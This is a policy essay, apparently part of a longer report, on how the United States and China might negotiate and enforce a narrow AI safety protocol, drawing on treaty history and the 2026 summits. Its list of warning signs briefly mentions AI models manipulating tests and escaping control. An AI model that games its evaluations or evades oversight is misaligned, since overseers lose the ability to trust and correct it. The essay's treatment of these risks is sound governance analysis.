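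China already faces American export controls on the best chips and is building its own chip industry, so a threat to cut off chips would have little force. The United States would first have to offer more access in return for joining, and then make that access depend on compliance. That would be controversial in Washington, but keeping the controls unchanged could add to Chinese distrust. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Sanctions that only one side can impose would seem to confirm that fear.

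### When cheating would pay

A government considering a violation has to weigh what it could gain against what it could lose. Let G be the gain if nobody detects the violation, L the loss if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. Cheating then has an average value of (1 − p)G − pL, so the government should expect to lose by it when

pL > (1 − p)G

The less likely detection is, the larger the loss has to be.

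| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 0.11 times the gain |
| 50% | More than the gain |
| 25% | More than 3 times the gain |
| 10% | More than 9 times the gain |
| 1% | More than 99 times the gain |

In practice, p has to be the chance that other states both detect and punish the violation. If they detected half of all violations but punished only a fifth of those, p would be 10 percent, and the loss would have to exceed nine times the gain. A veto that blocks punishment can therefore weaken deterrence as much as poor inspections can.

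Slow violations are easier to deter. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project takes one month, the loss from being caught must exceed nine times the gain from escaping detection to deter it. If it takes a year, the chance of finding it rises to 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent, and a loss of about 0.4 times the gain is enough. Measures that force a violator to use fewer chips and take longer therefore help deterrence, even if they don't make the project impossible.

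A breach is harder to deter if a single success brings a lasting lead. If a lead is worth 10 points a year and lasts 20 years, the gain is 200 points, and a penalty of 30 points deters cheating only when the chance of detection is above 87 percent. The formula also assumes that a government caught cheating loses what it gained. But other states can't make a government forget how it trained a model, and may not be able to make it delete every copy. If the government keeps the gain even when caught, pL must exceed G to deter cheating. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to be more than ten times the gain.

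A government that gained a decisive military advantage by breaking the rules could also ignore sanctions, so punishment afterwards would come too late. For a breach of that kind, a protocol would have to rely on detecting the project and stopping its training runs before it succeeded.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether a state would gain much by cheating. They argue that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the system and damage to liberal democracy. In their view, states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers that neither races but might race out of fear that the other will. They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by cheating whatever the other did.

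Suppose a government expects to gain 200 points from a successful secret project but sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would mean a loss of 4,000 points. Its average gain is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 4,000, or −220 points, so it wouldn't want to cheat even if nobody was watching. It would mainly need reassurance that its rival had stopped. But a government that put the chance of losing control at 1 percent would expect to gain 158 points. Goldstein and Salib write that racers hope to win unassailable military dominance and fear possible annihilation if they come second. Governments that believe this and think they can control the technology will need stronger deterrents.

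### Chips, cloud services and shared benefits

An embargo on chips mainly limits what a country can do later, because the chips it already has would keep working. Cutting off cloud services is much faster, since a provider can close an account within hours. That would stop a small developer that rents foreign computers, but it would have little effect on a large company with its own data centers.

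Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could each install switches that can permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. Or governments could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Under any of these, a state would lose considerably more by cheating. But either country could also use its switch in an ordinary dispute, and hackers could try to use it too. Neither government is likely to accept such a switch in data centers that its economy or armed forces depend on.

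A member could also lose benefits the treaty gave it. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Goldstein and Salib go further and propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Shared benefits give a government something to lose from the day it joins. They work best as a continuing service, because a joint laboratory could suspend a country's access to a model but couldn't take back weights it had already handed over.

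The country that was behind would also want protection in case the leader stopped sharing. It could keep its own researchers and chips ready, which would give the leader a reason to honour the bargain. But the same researchers and chips would also let the country that was behind cheat sooner.

### Trade with countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol has the best-known measures against non-parties. It took effect in 1989, and from 1990 its parties could not import the main ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside it. From 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries either. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

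These measures reduced the two main advantages of staying out. A non-party couldn't take over the market that members had given up, and a company gained less by moving its factory to a non-party. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. Earth.Org's *3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail* treats the Montreal Protocol as a notable exception because it phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Nobody can say exactly how much of this success was due to the trade limits, since companies had also found substitutes and a fund paid many of poorer countries' costs.

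An AI protocol could adapt the same rules. Parties would not sell AI chips or rent cloud computing to non-parties, and would not let their companies buy access to frontier models from developers in those states. A non-party could regain access by accepting the same inspections as members.

The export ban would be much easier to enforce than the import ban, because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, although smuggling would continue. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but model weights cross borders over the internet, and a medicine or computer program designed with a forbidden model would show no trace of it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a milder version of this problem with goods that were made using the banned chemicals but didn't contain them, such as some electronics. In 1993 they decided that banning those goods was not feasible.

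### The threat to withdraw

Nearly every arms control treaty lets a state leave, and a state can use that right whether it is breaking the rules itself or responding to another state's violation. The United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its programme.

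In an agreement between only the United States and China, the main penalty for cheating might be that the other side resumes its AI work. The threat is easy to carry out, but doing so would harm both countries if they were right to fear the technology. A government might therefore doubt that its rival would follow through. Smaller responses, such as suspending the exchange of test results or delaying a promised shipment of chips, would be more believable.

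MIRI's draft would make leaving difficult. A state would have to cite extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests and give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to destroy its large groups of AI chips or hand them over. Afterwards, other states could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to leave would have little reason to cooperate, and North Korea did not when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

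Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting members withdraw with only four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data center. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers analysed. Finke also argues that a state without an acceptable way to withdraw is more likely to break the agreement, especially because reputation would be its main reason to comply.

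A short notice period for withdrawal protects members against outsiders but gives them less protection from each other. In four months, a data center with 100,000 H100s could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The protocol could let a state leave after four months but require it to keep its data centers open to inspectors until the last day, so that it couldn't secretly prepare a forbidden run during the notice period.

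### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

In September 2026, Wagman proposed a way for the United States and China to act before anyone could gain a decisive lead. They would agree on warning signs that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, and on which specific steps developers would then slow or pause. They would not have to agree on privacy, censorship, military AI or how fast the technology should advance.

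Wagman's possible warning signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The proposal relies on deterrence rather than trust. Agreeing in advance on how to slow or stop AI development would also spare governments from negotiating during an emergency.

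Of these signs, outsiders could more easily see power use and chip purchases, which leave records outside the company. Most evidence of how much research AI is doing stays inside it. Even METR's reviewers, who had confidential data, couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two rival governments would probably disagree about such cases, and each would suspect the other of choosing the interpretation that suited it. The agreement would need a body that could declare, without either government's consent, that a warning sign had appeared.

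An earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), recommends that independent panels of public and private experts do this. Compliance would bring market access and cooperation, and violations would become steadily more expensive. The model is the FATF, where Wagman chaired a group on risk. The FATF worked without lengthy treaty ratification and reached countries outside its membership through a network of regional bodies. According to Lawfare, that network now covers more than 200 economies.

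The FATF's record suggests that listing can work on medium-sized countries. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates both carried out reforms to get off the grey list. The record is less encouraging for large countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on the grey list or the black list. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, and also wants a broader coalition, such as the G20, to put lasting pressure on both.

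### What 224 studies of treaties found

The best general evidence on whether enforcement matters is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022. Over ten years, they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

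Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable effects overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

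Some treaties may have done harm. The studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could sign an AI safety protocol for the same reason.

The finding supports writing penalties into a protocol, but it doesn't prove that penalties cause compliance. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and that alone could make those treaties look more effective. The review also covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it excluded the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that most resemble a US-China deal. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a group of treaties can show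 no measurable effects because nobody has studied it well enough.

Oversight by itself made no difference, which suggests that AI inspections will achieve little if nothing happens after inspectors find a violation. Inspections still matter, because states can't fairly punish a secret training run that nobody has found.

### Two powers, a core group or all states

The review also found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums had smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy more governments. This is an argument for starting with a small group of states. Any global approach to AI safety would still depend on cooperation between the United States and China, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

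A treaty between the United States and China could cover most frontier development and would have simple rules, but it would be easy to undermine. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. An American company could also move its next training run to a country with cheap electricity and no rules. Finke adds that if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, the members might be able to claim a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes justify leaving a treaty under the Vienna Convention.

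A core group could close some of these gaps. Finke considers an agreement among China and the members of NATO, which would cover the Netherlands and its chip-making machines. Taiwan would be the most useful addition, but most governments don't recognise it as a state and China would be very unlikely to accept it as a party. The United States could partly solve this through its own export rules, which already apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. States outside the agreement would then have to rely on smuggled chips, older stock or new suppliers. They could still download any powerful model whose weights a company in a member state had published, so the group would need to limit the release of weights as well as the sale of chips.

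Cass-Beggs and colleagues would allow a core group to adopt the protocol first but want it to apply to every country eventually, so that no state can impose unacceptable risks on the rest. Starting with all states would give the rules more legitimacy and leave companies no country outside the protocol to move to. But it would also let many more governments delay or weaken the text, and some would join without being able to enforce it. A developer could then operate from the member with the weakest regulator, as shipowners register vessels in countries with light rules. Trade limits on non-parties would not prevent this, because that country would be a party.

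Starting with the United States, China and the main chip suppliers makes the most sense while few other countries can train a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month takes about 100,000 H100s, which most governments could not assemble quickly or in secret. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, about 3,700 of the same chips could train an equally able model in a month three years later. The founding members would have to bring in most other countries with large data centers before then. The Montreal rule would help, because a government that wasn't ready to join could keep buying chips as long as it accepted the inspections.

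## Whether a narrow protocol leads to earlier agreement

A core group of states would first have to agree on a text, and they couldn't take long over it while training gets cheaper every year. Supporters of a safety protocol believe that leaving most AI issues out would save time. Their argument has four premises:

1. All states want to avoid a catastrophe, whatever else they disagree about.
2. Negotiators finish sooner when they have fewer issues to settle.
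3. The danger may arrive before states could conclude a broad treaty.
4. States can extend a narrow text later.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give three reasons for making the safety protocol an early priority: the harm could be enormous, it could come within a few years or less, and societies share an interest in preventing it. The size of the harm explains why a protocol matters, but doesn't make one quicker to negotiate. Their claim that safety may be somewhat easier to agree on depends on the shared interest, and they still expect reaching any agreement in time to be extremely challenging.

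### A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe

Governments say they share this interest. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In September 2026 Bessent said the American and Chinese governments wanted a common understanding of the main AI risks, including agents that escape control, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報).

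Even governments that fear the same disaster may disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose a protocol would cost a country $100 billion in lost growth and prevent a catastrophe that would cost it $50 trillion. A government that puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 percent should value the protocol at $500 billion and sign, while one that puts it at 0.1 percent should value it at $50 billion and refuse. Estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

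A state may also hope that others will bear the burden. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say cooperation on AI is unusually hard partly because there are strong national and private incentives to break joint commitments. So the first premise is true, but it gives little support to the argument for a narrow protocol.

### The test ban of 1963

Simple arithmetic supports a short agenda. If negotiators had an 80 percent chance of settling any one issue within two years, their chance of settling all nine issues on CIGI's list of possible protocols in that time would be 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. This assumes that the issues are equally hard and that progress on one doesn't affect the others, and both assumptions are doubtful. Weaponization and loss of control may be harder to settle than most of the others, because they involve armed forces and the most valuable companies.

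The Partial Test Ban Treaty is probably the best historical case for narrowing a treaty's scope. In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests, but the talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

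In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their nuclear test ban because they couldn't agree how to verify that part. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished in ten days, and the treaty took effect on October 10. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check from outside the other's territory. An AI protocol on the same pattern would begin with duties such as declaring large data centers, and leave out a ban on secret research until somebody knew how to verify it.

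However, a narrow text had been available for years. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, Western governments proposed banning only above-ground tests, and the Soviet government refused each time. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, and people in many countries were angry about radioactive fallout. Both powers had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests and knew they could continue underground. Dropping the disputed issue made agreement possible, but the timing depended on political conditions.

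### The ozone treaties

Work on the ozone convention began in January 1982 and took more than three years. The resulting Vienna Convention of March 1985 mainly committed states to research and the exchange of information, and it set no limits on any chemical. Negotiators had also tried to agree on a protocol limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States, Canada and several other countries wanted to ban most CFC sprays, as some of them already had, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had.

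Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits. Talks on a protocol resumed that December and ended in Montreal on September 16, 1987, with an agreement to halve the use of the main CFCs over about a decade.

Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987, which is good evidence that they can agree on a narrow text quickly. It covered only eight chemicals, and negotiators didn't have to settle the rest of environmental policy first. But the problem was unusually easy. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could hope to sell the substitutes. An American government analysis found that the benefits to the United States, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs. Governments need little persuading to cut their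 own emissions when they expect to gain from it. The leading AI powers don't yet expect to gain from limiting their own companies.

### The climate treaties

The climate negotiations offer less support for the idea that a narrow protocol leads to earlier agreement. Governments began work on a convention in February 1991 and adopted it in May 1992. It covers gases from almost every part of the economy, so a broad subject did not prevent fairly quick agreement. Governments agreed quickly partly because the text was weak. It set richer countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels but did not bind them to do so.

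The specific duties came in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which set binding limits for industrialised countries. Five months before it was finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it took effect only in February 2005.

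The Kyoto Protocol covered a narrower subject than the convention but took far longer. Cutting emissions meant changing how whole economies produced energy, and the countries with limits feared losing business to those without them. The delay therefore had more to do with the cost of the duties than with the number of issues. A government that expects frontier AI to drive its economy could see limits on it as similarly costly.

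### How long agreement takes

The table compares the five agreements. The last column runs from the start of the talks on each text until it took effect.

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | July 1963 | July 1963 | October 1963 | Under 3 months |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
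| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Climate convention | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 1 month |
| Kyoto Protocol | August 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 6 months |

The figure for the test ban understates how long agreement took, since the Moscow talks followed almost five years of argument over a full ban. Even so, the table doesn't show that narrow texts were consistently agreed faster than broad ones. The broad climate convention took less than half as long as the Vienna Convention, which dealt only with ozone, and Kyoto was the slowest of all. The number of states also mattered. Three governments wrote the test ban, and it needed only their ratifications to take effect.

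Recent scares seem to have done more than narrow scope to speed up agreement. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and states concluded the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl. This is a problem for an AI protocol, which is meant to prevent the kind of disaster that might persuade governments to sign it.

The third premise, that a broad treaty could come too late, is plausible. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. None of the environmental treaties took effect nearly that fast. Even under a less alarming forecast, AI could change a lot in two years. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the pace METR measured in November, it would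 grow more than a hundredfold in the 25 months the Montreal Protocol took.

Short timelines are therefore a problem for narrow treaties as well, and favour an agreement among very few governments, with duties they can start carrying out before ratification. The United States and China could begin exchanging notices of large training runs under a political understanding and turn it into a treaty later.

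Both precedents also support writing the text in advance. The negotiators in Moscow had a Western draft from 1962 to work with, and those who met after Chernobyl had the IAEA's voluntary guidelines. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that preparing measures early makes governments less likely to respond badly to a sudden AI crisis. That is a sound reason to draft a narrow protocol now, even if no government is ready to sign it.

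### Whether states would extend it

The Montreal Protocol has grown from covering eight chemicals to nearly 100. In 1990 its parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. They had a procedure for tightening limits without fresh ratification, and substitutes became cheaper as companies learned to make them.

The 1963 test ban didn't grow in this way. Its preamble stated the aim of ending all nuclear test explosions, but a comprehensive treaty didn't open for signature until 1996, 33 years later, and it still isn't in force. Nuclear powers have carried out about 1,500 underground tests, most of them since 1963.

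Villalobos and Maas find that protocols usually take effect long after their parent conventions. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Two protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention took effect 10 and 21 years after the convention did. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention by only four months, but that gap is a little misleading because the Vienna Convention had taken three and a half years to enter into force.

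Extending a treaty to new members can be just as slow. The Council of Europe drew up a convention on cybercrime in 2001 and opened it to other countries. Villalobos and Maas note that India has stayed out and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither helped negotiate it. If the United States and China wrote an AI protocol alone, other governments might resent it for the same reason.

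The fourth premise therefore holds only if the first text is easy to extend. It would need a procedure for adding duties and a fixed date for the first review. The founding members could also let other governments comment on drafts before signing. This would take a few weeks and might prevent years of resentment.

### One convention or separate treaties

A safety protocol could be part of a wider convention or stand alone. Villalobos and Maas call the second option the "piecemeal approach", in which states regulate one part of a problem without setting up a way to reach later agreements. One advantage is that stand-alone treaties on weapons of mass destruction usually contain more precise duties and stronger checks than framework conventions. A vague convention can also slow progress, because some governments treat its minimum duties as the most they need to do.

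They still prefer a convention for AI, for two main reasons. A single treaty written under pressure could lock in poor rules for decades, since multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Separate treaties could also divide countries into blocs. They imagine the United States and its allies making one agreement on testing models, with fairly light duties. China would lead another for poorer countries that feel excluded, with stronger promises to share AI's benefits and stricter rules on risk. Two UN resolutions in 2024 showed a similar division. The American-led one was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese-led one was about helping countries build their own capacity.

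The fear that poor rules will become permanent is convincing for numerical limits, which go out of date quickly. It is less convincing for a duty to report serious incidents, because such a duty can remain useful as the technology changes. The division that Villalobos and Maas describe also looks less certain now that the United States and China are discussing AI safety directly, though a deal between the two could divide them from other countries.

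Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid convention that sets firm duties only where states already agree. It would also list further protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. CIGI's plan pairs a general convention with quick cooperation among the main powers on safety. Both proposals are broader than the four-premise argument suggests. Under both, governments would be promised from the start that their other concerns will be heard.

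The extra convention would be worth having only if it did not delay the safety text. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest keeping it light and leaving most new institutions to the protocols. If even a light convention met difficulties, the United States and China would do better to conclude the safety rules separately than to wait for it.

### Bargains across issues

A longer agenda can make agreement easier, because governments can trade concessions. Suppose a safety protocol is worth 5 points to a country with frontier AI companies and minus 1 to a poorer country, which would have to pay for inspectors. An access protocol is worth 4 points to the poorer country and minus 2 to the richer one. Each country would reject one of the protocols if they came up separately, but together they give each country 3 points.

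Kyoto finally took effect with help from such a bargain, which gave Russia a reason to ratify that had nothing to do with greenhouse gases. In May 2004 the European Union accepted terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help the protocol's chances in Russia. Russia's ratification in November brought the protocol into force three months later.

Adding issues can also make negotiations very long. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a single package from 1973 to 1982, and it did not enter into force until 1994. Naval powers secured free passage through straits, and coastal states gained wider rights over fish and oil. An AI package of that kind might attract more countries than a safety protocol, but it would almost certainly be slower.

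Poorer states may still insist on some of the bargain. Many of them ranked help with AI capacity first in the UN's 2026 consultations. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had to address a similar demand. It promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

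China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for the costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties kept the treaty's subject narrow and helped poorer countries pay to comply. An AI protocol could similarly fund testing laboratories and secure data centers in poorer countries without first settling how the world should share the profits from AI.

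Leaving the profits until later would not satisfy everyone, and CIGI's paper contains a good argument against it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour promises to share the gains from AI if they make them before the gains arrive. If agreeing on safety takes five years and AI makes its owners enormously rich in the meantime, the poorer states will have missed their best chance to secure a share. A small founding group could start without them, but it would need many of them later and should expect them to demand more for joining.

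### Agreements that ask for little

A weak first treaty can also relieve the pressure for a stronger one. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, fallout and public protest against testing both declined. The treaty may also have encouraged underground tests, which it still allowed, because President Kennedy promised American military leaders an extensive programme of them to win their support.

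Governments could not agree on a full test ban in 1963, however, and another year of protest might have produced no treaty at all. The partial ban ended most of the fallout, which benefited the people who were breathing it in. For AI, the comparable danger is that politicians sign an agreement to share information and then tell voters they have dealt with the risk. Setting dates for the next negotiations, as Villalobos and Maas propose, would at least make it embarrassing for them to stop there.

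The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The more a treaty changes what governments do, which they called its "depth", the more reason governments have to cheat and the stronger the enforcement it needs. The failed CFC proposals of 1985 were shallow in this sense, since each side wanted a rule it already followed.

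If this argument is right, the speed of an agreement is a poor measure of its success. If the United States and China quickly promised to continue the model tests their companies already run, both would probably comply, and very little would change. A shallow agreement can still help by creating contacts and habits that a deeper one needs. But we would learn little from it about whether either government would accept a duty that requires sacrifice, such as stopping a leading company's training run.

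### The September call for a slowdown

A recent test began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on the need for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) says the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse the idea.

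This resembles DuPont's change of position in 1986, when a leading company stopped opposing limits on its own product. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and an AI company has nothing similar to sell if it pauses its best model. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time. The companies' proposals depend on rivals joining in and, to some extent, on government regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

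The companies agreed very quickly, which supports the idea that a single, urgent safety question can bring rivals together. But the American government did not join them. Huamani and Chan list Trump's resistance among the main obstacles, along with profit and global competition.

### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI as part of their trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held an initial dialogue on AI during the eighth round in New York, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻. The same round covered reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

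On September 24, the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two presidents still agreed to the incident channel and to further dialogue.

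The White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use the term.

The channel is the best evidence from the autumn for starting with a narrow protocol. The presidents agreed to it within a week of Bessent's announcement of the American proposal, even though they disagreed about safeguards. But the agreement is shallow, since neither side has to limit anything its companies do. The talks also offered both governments tariff cuts, so the episode is not enough to establish whether the short AI agenda or the wider bargain led to the quick agreement.

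The two governments' sentences about the channel and the dialogue do not mention American export controls on AI chips. Leaving chips out probably helped, because neither side had to give way in an old and bitter dispute to set up an alert system. But the controls continued to affect the relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the leaders met again in November. An incident channel can function during a dispute over chips, but a treaty that limited training would be much harder to separate from it, because the same chips determine how much each side can train.

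### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes. China's public position is thus broader than the American one, and a minimal text would suit Trump better than Xi.

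Some headlines said Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase goes back to Trump, who told NBC News that they both thought guardrails, at least minimal ones, would be positive. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T. based on Reuters.

The official Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and the only agreement it records is on a general action plan. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account says that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore best read as Trump's description of a conversation, which does not oblige either government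 to act.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is accurate, it would be a small example of a narrow commitment growing within two years, since the 2024 understanding between the two countries covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account includes only a general remark by Xi about human control, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan once.

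It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Bessent had said before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so officials may have discussed AI there without calling it a separate session. The talks were still due on November 17, and on November 24 a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), described them as scheduled for that month. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting reports no result from the talks.

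In the commentary, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a harder test of the narrow approach than the incident channel, because a common rule on releases could delay a product that one government wants its companies to sell.
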